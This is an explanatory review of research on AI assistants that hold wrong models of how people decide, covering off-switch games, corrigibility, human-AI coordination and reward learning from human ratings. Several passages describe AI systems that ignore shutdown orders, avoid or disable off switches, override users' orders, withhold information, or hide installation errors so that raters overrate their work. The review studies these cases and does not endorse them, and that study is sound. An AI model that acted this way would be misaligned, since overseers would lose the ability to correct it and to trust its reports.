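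In practice the assistant has to estimate these things, and overestimating how often she follows suggestions does more harm than underestimating it. If it thinks she follows 80% of suggestions when she really follows 25%, it sends her right and expects her to average 0.74, but she averages 0.44. If it makes the opposite mistake, it sends her left and she gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.74 she could have averaged but no worse than she would do alone. Dieckow and Murena found something similar when they gave the assistant wrong parameters in a larger task, in which a user crosses a grid towards a target while some landmarks attract her and others repel her. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often she would follow its suggestions.

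Dieckow and Murena, whose users were all simulated, also tested an assistant that starts with no knowledge of the user and learns her habits as it goes. On a grid with strongly repellent areas, it did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move, provided the user followed no more than 30% of suggestions. When the user moved at random, the two did about equally well. They take this as a sign that their method can cope with a wrong agent model, but a random user seems an easy case because she has no consistent habits for the assistant to misread.

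### Partners who expect copies of themselves

An assistant that works beside someone can't rely on her to reject its mistakes, because it takes actions itself. It also needs to predict her actions to choose its own. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that wrong predictions about a person do more harm in teamwork than in competition. In one of its examples, a program playing against a person expects to score 3, but the person makes a mistake and the program scores 7. In a matching example with a shared score, the program expects its partner to make the best move and plans for 8. The partner makes a different move and they both get 1, the worst possible result.

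A common way to train game-playing programs is self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, this amounts to modelling the partner as an agent that decides as the program does. Carroll and colleagues tested this model on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and they often get in each other's way.

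The programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a simulated person based on recordings of human players. Carroll and colleagues also trained a program to work with a different simulated person, based on other recordings of people playing in the same kitchens. This program did much better, although its model of people was crude.

Sixty people then each played with one type of program in five kitchens. The program trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than those trained by self-play or with a population of other programs. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two types in the rest. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around their partner's habits. In one kitchen, the self-play program used only the top pot and would wait for soup there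 while the person filled the bottom one.

A model of human behavior could also make things worse. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that chose its moves by explicitly predicting its partner's. It did well when it had the simulated person's exact policy, but when it used the model based on the other recordings, it got stuck in loops and its scores could be much lower.

These results are from 2019, and later work has complicated the explanation. Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that the human model helped only because it exposed the program to more varied situations. They suggested testing this by training one program on many kitchens, which might force self-play to produce more general habits. Jha and colleagues did something close to this in 2025. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that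 Jha's team found self-play across many computer-generated kitchens could produce a program that worked well with people. So at least some of the original problem seems to have come from training in a single kitchen.

Training in varied kitchens can still leave a program unprepared for a new partner. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler task in which two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two places. A program trained by self-play on many layouts coped well with new layouts, but its performance dropped with an unfamiliar partner. It had learned its own convention for choosing the place, and it could not learn from playing with itself that other players might have a different one.

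Their own method trains several programs by self-play on many layouts, then trains a new program to work with all of them, including early versions that play badly. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, this method scored higher than five others, and players rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The program also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was competent, and otherwise used it to complete a soup in another pot.

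None of these methods trained on recordings of people, so the study can't show whether a human model would add anything. It does suggest that a program can work fairly well with people by preparing for many kinds of partner, without an accurate model of any particular person. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) supports this. It reports that programs trained with a range of deliberately poor partners did well with 40 people, although teams of a person and a program still generally scored lower than pairs of programs.

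Training partners need to vary in what they want as well as in how well they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, which takes more steps for the same result. A program that has practised only with partners who maximise the score has only encountered onion soup, so it ruins the player's tomato soup when it tries to help.

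Training with a human model doesn't guarantee flexibility either. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with the programs that Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the one trained with a human model. In the simplest kitchen, if a person did something slightly unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the programs might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though they could do every step needed to make more soup.

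### A crude model that gives the right help

An assistant can help well even when its model of an agent is wrong about many things. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that take sustained effort for little immediate reward, such as exercises for an injured shoulder. Each day the assistant can do nothing, make the exercises feel less burdensome (with a badge, for instance), or help the person give more weight to the future by imagining it vividly. Each intervention has a downside, and its effect is temporary.

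In this very simple model, the person is somewhere on a line between the start and full recovery. Each day she exercises or doesn't, and she may move forward, slip back or give up. She weighs the burden of exercising against the eventual benefit, which she discounts at an ordinary rate.

In this model, the best plan for the assistant always divides the line into three stretches, any of which may be empty. In the first, the person is so far from recovery that helping is impossible or not worthwhile. The assistant intervenes in the second. In the third, she is close enough to recovery to carry on by herself. Nofshin and colleagues prove that if the best plan for a real person has this shape, however complicated she is, some setting of the simple model produces the same plan. For example, an intervention might backfire and make someone less willing to exercise. The simple model can't represent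 this, but it can represent an intervention that has no effect, and in both cases the assistant should leave her alone.

They also simulated people for whom this guarantee doesn't hold. In each of twelve tests, they broke one assumption, first mildly and then severely, and compared the simple model with five alternatives. Some of these learned from the person's behaviour without assuming how she decides, and others gave everyone the same help. The figures below are the assistant's average reward on the sixth attempt at the task, and numbers closer to zero are better.

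| What the simple model gets wrong | Mild: simple model | Mild: best alternative | Severe: simple model | Severe: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her chance of slipping back varies from day to day | −5.1 | −14.8 | −5.2 | −13.4 |
| Her discount rate varies from day to day | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Her choices are partly random | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| It misjudges how far she is from the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

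Nofshin and colleagues report that the simple model won nine of the twelve mild tests. In the severe tests, it was clearly worse than the best alternative only when it misjudged the agent's distance to the goal. That mistake is serious because the whole plan depends on where she is on the line, and misjudging it makes the assistant intervene at the wrong times. Misjudging how close she was to giving up did less damage.

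The simple model's main advantage is that an assistant can learn its few parameters quickly. An assistant that makes no assumptions about how people decide may need hundreds of attempts, and a patient would have given up long before that. So a fair test often compares an assistant that uses a simple model with one that has hardly begun to learn.

The tests were easy for the simple model in some ways. Most of them made one of the model's parameters fluctuate around an average that it could represent, which is a milder error than a consistent bias. Nofshin and colleagues tested only one error at a time, and reported results only for simulated people who could reach their goal with ideal help. None of these people discounted hyperbolically, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for someone like Alice, who kept putting off her paper.

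### When the user has the wrong model of the assistant

A person can also misinterpret a prediction because she is wrong about how the system produced it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà, 2026) gives the example of a cancer doctor whose software predicts that a patient has two months to live. If the software learned from patients who had hardly any treatment, heavy treatment might help. If it learned from patients who had the heaviest treatment available, it might be kinder to spare this patient the side effects.

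Nyberg and colleagues simulated a doctor who reasons perfectly from her beliefs and chooses between 10 and 20 units of a drug. She gives the higher dose only if she expects it to add at least five months of life. Each unit actually adds one month, so the higher dose adds ten. Past patients of average weight received about 12 units and lived for about 16 months, and the software predicts about the same for a new patient of that weight.

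Suppose the doctor knows how well the drug works but wrongly believes that past patients received 30 units. She would have expected them to live for 34 months. If she is sure about the doses, she can explain the software's prediction of 16 months only by concluding that each unit adds 0.4 months. She then expects the higher dose to add only four months, so she gives the lower one instead of the higher one she would have chosen without the software. Her patient loses ten months of life as a result.

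In this calculation, her false belief does harm only if she thinks past patients received more than 24 units, twice the true figure, because otherwise she makes the same decision. But Nyberg and colleagues found that false beliefs about other things, such as the kinds of patients in the software's data, could also make its predictions worse than no help.

The software can also correct a false belief. If the doctor knows the past doses but thinks each unit adds only 0.3 months, she will expect these patients to live less than eight months. From the prediction of 16 months, she learns that the drug works better than she thought, and she gives the higher dose. The same accurate prediction can help or harm her patient, depending on what she believes about the data behind it, so Nyberg and colleagues recommend thorough documentation and training for users.

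## When a wrong model leads an assistant to override the agent

A person can reject bad help only if the assistant gives her the chance. An assistant that can act on its own decides whether to ask first based on its estimates of how likely it is to be wrong and how likely she is to notice. Both estimates come from its agent model, so a wrong model can make it stop asking when it most needs correcting.

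### What an assistant gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an assistant that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The assistant wants whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know what the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the assistant has drafted an email. Sending it is worth 1 to the user if the draft is right and −1 if it is wrong. The assistant thinks the draft is right with probability p, and that she would make the correct decision about it with probability r. Then

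value of sending at once = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

value of asking = p × r − (1 − p) × (1 − r) = p + r − 1.

Asking is better by r − p. So an assistant that leans towards sending will ask only if it thinks she is more reliable than it is. If she is Boltzmann-rational, r is 1 / (1 + e^−β), which gives these gains from asking:

| β the assistant assumes | Her chance of deciding correctly | Assistant 60% sure | Assistant 80% sure | Assistant 99% sure |
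|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Infinity | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The bottom row illustrates the main theorem of *The Off-Switch Game*. If the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant is unsure whether the action is good or bad. An assistant that is certain what the action is worth has nothing to learn from her, so it will defer only if it thinks she never makes a mistake.

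For an assistant whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

gain from asking = σ² × (average slope of her approval) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules it).

Here μ is the assistant's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. The slope is how much more likely she is to approve the action as its value to her rises. If her decision had nothing to do with the action's value, the slope would be zero and asking her would be like leaving the decision to chance. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where deferring doesn't help. The car's objective is clear, and the toddler wouldn't know when to press an off switch.

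The Boltzmann rule also implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the email were worth 10 or −10, a user with β = 1 would decide wrongly only about once in 22,000 times, so the assistant would nearly always ask. But people may be least reliable about important decisions if those are also the hardest to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and calls the bell-curve and Boltzmann assumptions typically unrealistic.

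An assistant can do worse by either underestimating or overestimating the user. Suppose it is 80% sure its draft email is right, and that confidence is accurate. If the user decides correctly 95% of the time but the assistant assumes 73%, it sends the email without asking and gets 0.15 less on average than by asking. If she is right only 60% of the time but the assistant thinks she is always right, it asks and gets 0.20 less on average than by sending it. The loss is much larger when the assistant's confidence in its draft is also wrong. If only 30% of such drafts are right, sending them without asking averages −0.40, whereas asking a user who is right 95% of the time would average 0.25.

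These calculations assume that there is only one decision and that answering the assistant takes no effort. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about assistants that play the cooperative game described earlier, relaxes both assumptions. With 100 rounds to play, an assistant that is told to switch off after its first proposal has a reason to stay on, because it might have a better proposal for the next round. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", removes that reason. The problem is harder to deal with when answering takes effort. A household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless, so a good assistant will sometimes act without asking, even when it isn't sure.

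### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which she doesn't. A user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

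| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses her even though she reasons perfectly. If it could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and average 2.

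Giving the agent more information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant always asks when she knows only the first digit of her version number. Once she knows the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking.

The assistant also has to predict what she will infer from being asked. If she knows that it asks only about modern code, she can tell from the question that its code is modern. Garber and colleagues also model a person who ignores this clue, which they consider more realistic. Suppose that running modern code on version 1.0 has a payoff of −2 instead of −5. Someone who uses the clue will refuse on version 1.0, and the average payoff is still 1.75. Someone who ignores it will weigh +3 against −2 and agree, which lowers the average to 1.25. An assistant that wrongly assumed she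 would use the clue would expect its question to protect her when it wouldn't.

A false assumption about how a person decides could even lead an assistant to hide things from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) shows that an assistant can have a reason to withhold information from a Boltzmann-rational person even though it shares her goals. Suppose a train beats the bus by 1 minute on half of all days and by 11 minutes on the rest, and she values each minute at 1. With β = 1, if the assistant tells her each day's difference, she takes the bus on 27% of the 1-minute days and loses about 0.13 minutes a day on average. If she knows only that the train is 6 minutes faster on average, she almost never takes the bus and loses about 0.01 minutes a day. But a real commuter who learned that the train was a minute faster might take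 it every time. The assistant would then be withholding information to prevent a mistake that she would never make.

*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which this kind of assistant is sure to shut down when it should. They include two demanding conditions, that the person never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed and that the assistant knows what she has observed.

### Following orders or second-guessing them

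The off-switch game takes the assistant's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that learns what a person wants from her orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks she would prefer. The paper measures the robot's obedience, the chance that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage", how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys.

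If the robot's model is right, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience. The two are the same only if the person never gives a wrong order. Otherwise the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. A less reliable person eventually gains more from a robot that can disobey, but the robot takes longer to learn from her orders because they are weaker evidence.

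Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. A wrong β makes no difference to a robot that acts on whichever goal makes the orders most probable, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards. But it can affect the theoretically optimal robot, which also considers how likely each goal was to begin with. In the folder example, the assistant started out 70% sure that the user wanted her photos. Suppose she orders it to open her invoices. If the assistant thinks 73% of her orders are right, it favours invoices and obeys. If it thinks 65% are right, it gives invoices a probability of only 44% and opens the photos instead.

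Leaving out something the person cares about is more serious. For example, a booking assistant might score each flight by a weighted sum of only price and journey time.

| Flight | Price | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 2 |
| B | $200 | 3 |
| C | $300 | 4 |

The traveller orders flight B because it is the only one that takes dogs. Whatever weights the assistant tries, B's score is halfway between the other two, so B can never be the best flight. The assistant has to treat her order as a mistake, and would book A if it thought she liked cheap, short flights. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too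 many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check for missing features, in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their test). For each order, it works out which goal would best explain that order alone, and whether it would have chosen the same action given that goal. If the robot has the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not harm the performance of the others.

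The check would catch the booking assistant's error if the traveller often ordered flights like B. But it can't catch an error that lets the assistant explain every order. In the earlier example of an agent choosing between one unit now and an item tomorrow, an assistant that ignores discounting can explain either choice. If the agent takes the unit, the assistant concludes that the item is worth less than 1, and if the agent waits, it concludes that the item is worth more. The assistant would pass the check perfectly and then start overriding the agent.

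Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found another way this can fail. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, but always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. During a trial period, it watches the person repeatedly choose the good action and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. After the trial, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could forever ignore orders to shut down.

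### A robot with a sign error

Carey's main example is a programming mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has a plus where it should have a minus, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A robot with this fault takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is really worth −50, which reduces the person's average outcome by 2.5. She can't gain more than 2 in the other cases, so on average she would be better off without the robot.

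Letting her order a shutdown halfway through doesn't help. The faulty robot thinks carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth nothing, so it ignores her. It may be quite uncertain about what she wants, but continuing looks better to it under every possibility it considers.

The theorems in *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?* don't apply here, because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions from the evidence. Carey argues that this undermines the off switch as a safeguard, since people need one most when something else in the system has gone wrong. The robot in the example has a wrong model of what the person might want, not of how she decides. But Carey expects wrong starting probabilities or discount rates to cause similar problems, and the now-or-tomorrow example shows that a wrong model of how the agent decides can too.

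Suppose that agent has ordered the item for tomorrow, and the assistant can swap it for one unit, also tomorrow. The item is really worth 3, so the agent would lose 2 from the swap. The assistant thinks the item is worth 0.75, so it expects the swap to gain 0.25. It also thinks the agent would approve only 62% of the time, so it expects to gain only 0.16 by asking first. It therefore makes the swap without asking. If it had asked, the agent would have refused 73% of the time, and the average loss would have been 0.54 instead of 2.

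### Would a wide enough prior prevent this?

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports how Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, answered this kind of objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that an AI could resist being switched off, learn everything it could about what people want, and then act on a conclusion that was still badly wrong. Russell replied that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior (its starting probabilities) ruled out the true one. With a wide enough prior, he argued, the AI would stay uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission.

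This answers Carey's sign error, provided the prior allows for such an error. But in the swap example, the assistant can still make the mistake even if its prior includes the true goal. Suppose it initially considers the item equally likely to be worth 0.75 or 3. It will stop asking about the swap once the probability of 3 falls below about 5%. If the agent takes the immediate unit just once, that probability falls to 2.8%. Because the assistant has the wrong model of how the agent decides, it treats the agent's choice as evidence against the true goal.

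The prior therefore has to cover decision processes as well as goals. Suppose the assistant also considers that the item might be worth 3 to an agent that discounts tomorrow's rewards to a quarter. No number of choices between now and tomorrow can separate this explanation from the false one, 0.75 without discounting. If these are the only two explanations left, what the assistant does about the swap depends on how much probability it gives the true one:

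| Probability of the true explanation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Makes the swap without asking |
| 6% to 22% | Asks |
| Above 22% | Leaves the order alone |

So a wider prior can restore deference, but only if it gives the right explanation enough weight from the start or the assistant also sees the agent make other kinds of choices.

Yudkowsky replies to Russell that an AI can stop deferring while still uncertain. It will stop once it no longer expects to learn anything worth the trouble of finding out, and then act on its average estimate. *The Off-Switch Game* concedes part of this. The person's decision is the only source of information in the game, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there were other sources, a robot might disable its switch, consult them and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might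 not value learning, or might value it and still fail to learn people's real preferences.

Russell also argues that a slightly wrong goal would be fine, because people who got 99.9% of what they could have had would probably still be much better off than without the AI's help. That seems right, but it assumes that the error has small consequences. Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the agent model needn't lead to a small error in the goal.

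Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues, more precisely, that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the AI knows exactly what form it takes, and that deference fails when the AI's model of how people decide, or its prior over their values, is wrong. The swap example supports this view, since the assistant with the right model would have left the order alone.

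### Off switches that don't rely on the model

Carey proposes instead making shutdown independent of the assistant's reasoning. If the robot with the sign error has to obey shutdown orders, the person can tell it to take the safe action and switch it off if it does anything else. She then earns 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

A faulty robot may still find a way to stop her giving the order. In another version of the game, it can take a route on which she has no chance to switch it off. Carey considers two ways of removing its reason to do so:

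- **A large reward for shutting down.** Even a robot that works properly then switches itself off, so it is no use to anyone.
- **A reward equal to what it expected from carrying on.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot anything at all. If avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as parts it can reuse, the robot avoids it.

Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can check thoroughly and that can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't show how to build one.

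Later work has tried to supply those incentives. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result depends on an AI already trying to serve the human's goals, and offers a method meant to make an AI with any goal accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the assistant a small set of separate reward functions, including a penalty tied to whether its off switch still works, and proves that they are enough in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such a penalty still requires the assistant to understand what its switch does, but that is probably easier to get right than a model of how a person makes decisions.

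## Assumptions about people inside language-model assistants

Designers gave the assistants described so far either a model of the agent or a way to learn one. Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from text to predict what comes next, usually have neither, but they still acquire assumptions about how people decide. Some come from the formula that turns people's ratings into a training signal, and others from the training text or from practice with simulated users. Researchers have found errors in assumptions from all these sources, but most findings show only a mismatch with real people, and very few show that the mismatch harmed anyone.

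### The rater in the training formula

Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater compares two responses and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses that raters prefer, and the developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

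P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

This is the Boltzmann-rational rule for a choice between two options. The reward model infers raters' values from their choices, so training an assistant this way is a form of reward inference that uses the formula as its agent model.

The formula allows for random errors but not systematic ones. If raters tend to mistake a confident tone for accuracy, they will pick confident answers more often, and the reward model will score those answers higher, as if raters valued confidence itself. The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from indecision. Suppose 73% of raters always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones. The pooled choices look the same as if everyone had a mild preference for short answers, so an assistant trained on them may give short answers to people who always prefer long ones.

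It also assumes that raters know what they are comparing. If they see everything that happened and follow the formula, enough comparisons will reveal how much better one course of events is than another. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what happens when raters see only part of the assistant's work, as when it searches the web or runs commands in the background. They kept the Boltzmann-rational rule, though they say it is false in practice, because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

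### An installation that fails silently

In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. After installing the driver, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA and log any errors, or try with the error messages suppressed. The outcome is worth 11 to the rater if both installations work and 1 if the assistant stops after the driver. If CUDA fails, the outcome is worth −4, or −5 if the assistant also hid the failure.

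When the log shows only that the driver is installed, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she values that log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. This is better than the −4 she gives to a log with an error in it. If half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed, the averages are:

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Real value | Value as the rater judges it |
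|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The reward model is trained as if the rater saw everything, so it learns the right-hand column and the assistant learns to hide errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that such a log concealed a failure. In general the threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where r is how much she minds the concealment itself, which is 1 here. If r were 5, she would only have to be more than 50% sure.

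But a suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure will value stopping at −4.4, although it is worth 1. She correctly values trying CUDA and logging the errors at −2.5 on average. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which leaves her 3.5 worse off on average than if it had stopped.

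Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same log, an assistant that learns to look best instead of doing what is best must show at least one of them. It makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best assistant would, sacrifices real value so that she underestimates its work less, or does both. The result also covers direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model.

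They then gave the learning system a correct model of what the rater believed. This led to the right action in three of the four simulated cases where ordinary training had led to the wrong one, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks them equally likely, her choices fit a value of 11 for each, but they fit equally well if an ordinary success is worth 1 and a success with messages suppressed is worth 21. An assistant that settles on the second pair of values has a strong reason to suppress messages.

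Where there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But their upper bound on the error in the values is proportional to the size of those values, so a slight mistake about the rater's beliefs could still matter when the stakes are high.

No real person took part in these experiments, but Lang and Forré (2025) describe two cases that did involve people in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In an early simulation, people watched videos of a robot hand and sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that language models had misled people who lacked the time or skill to check answers and programs properly, so they thought the work was better than it was. The second case is the most direct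 evidence of harm discussed here, because people formed false beliefs about work they might have relied on.

### Interpreting a rating by what the rater believed

Lang and Forré propose attributing a rating to what the rater thought she saw rather than what happened. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a hand grasped a ball, and assume that the rater adds up the values of the features she believes are present.

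Suppose a person scoring videos of a hand trying to grasp a ball cares only about whether it succeeds and how many seconds it takes. She gives one video a score of 8, believing that the hand grasped the ball in two seconds. She gives another −3, believing that the hand tried for three seconds and missed. The second score implies that each second lowers the score by 1, so the first implies that a grasp raises it by 10. If the hand in the first video really missed, an assistant that knows what she believed can value that behaviour at −2 instead of 8.

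The method works only if her beliefs vary enough between videos. If she thought every video showed a grasp in two seconds, her score of 8 could equally mean that a grasp is worth 8 and time doesn't matter. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if her ratings leave no doubt about the value of anything that could really happen.

Nobody could list every feature a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré also consider models that "cover" the true one. A covering model can represent every combination of real values and ratings that the true model allows, and if it is also complete, it can safely replace the true model. Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain the rater's concepts in some form.

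These two requirements are in tension because adding features makes a model more likely to cover the rater's real beliefs but also gives the assistant more ways to explain the same ratings. The proposal is still theoretical, and its main results assume the rater can give exact numerical scores.

### Gambles, sweets and electric shocks

A language model can also make wrong predictions about what people will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models that were current in 2024 on 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. For instance, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $11. The 50% chance has the higher expected value, at $5.50, but plenty of people would take the $5.

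The researchers asked each model to reason step by step and then predict what a person would choose. They then correlated its predictions with people's choices and with those of a rule that always picks the option with the higher expected value, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Whose answers | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
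| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

GPT-4o predicted people's choices almost as if everyone calculated expected values and acted on them. Asking for an immediate answer made the models less rational, but their predictions didn't correlate better with people's choices. In some cases, GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

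They also tested the reverse problem of inferring what someone wants from a choice. The models read about someone choosing between groups of sweets, and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Picking it over two others suggests a stronger liking than picking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.95 with a standard rational model, which inverts the Boltzmann-rational rule, and at 0.97 with people's ranking. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, its correlation with people's ranking was still 0.87.

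People also interpret one another as more rational than they are, which could make an assistant's mistakes hard to notice. If the assistant wrongly told Alice's friends that she kept putting off her paper because she didn't care about it, they might well agree. Raters could approve of such explanations for the same reason, and training on their ratings would then do little to correct the error.

These results show a mismatch but not harm, since no one acted on the models' predictions. The gambles were abstract, and the models had no information about the individuals who chose between them. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict other people's choices in the same gambles, so their study can't show whether a human adviser would have done better.

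### Whether newer models still do this

No one seems to have repeated these tests directly on current models. The closest evidence comes from *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), which uses a guessing game that tests how people reason about other people's reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected everyone else to do the same, they would all pick 0. But if the average is 36, two-thirds of it is 24, so a player who picks 0 because they assume everyone else is perfectly rational will lose.

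The models included GPT-4o, as well as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which are newer than those in Liu and colleagues' study. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, they assumed that people were more rational and strategic than they are. Stronger models have since replaced all of them.

Studies of more recent models mostly look at what the models choose for themselves. This is weaker evidence about what they expect of people, although Liu and colleagues got similar results whether they asked a model to predict a person's choice or to choose for itself. The findings on recent models are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless their instructions say otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models often answer questions about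 beliefs rationally, but that their answers to questions about preferences become more like people's.

Individual models also differ a great deal. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave several of them a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower one. The figures were 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 32% and 23% for Llama 4 Maverick. A developer can't assume every new model errs in the same direction.

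Even when an assistant knows something about a particular user, what she says she wants may conflict with what she has chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that predicted people's choices from their written instructions, their past choices, or both. When the instructions and past choices pointed to different predictions, agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 were significantly more likely than those built on GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. The paper suggests that this reflects differences in how the two companies train their models, which is plausible, but it didn't test this. Whatever the cause, an assistant's assumption about how far to trust a user's account of herself depends on which company's model she is using, and she probably doesn't know this.

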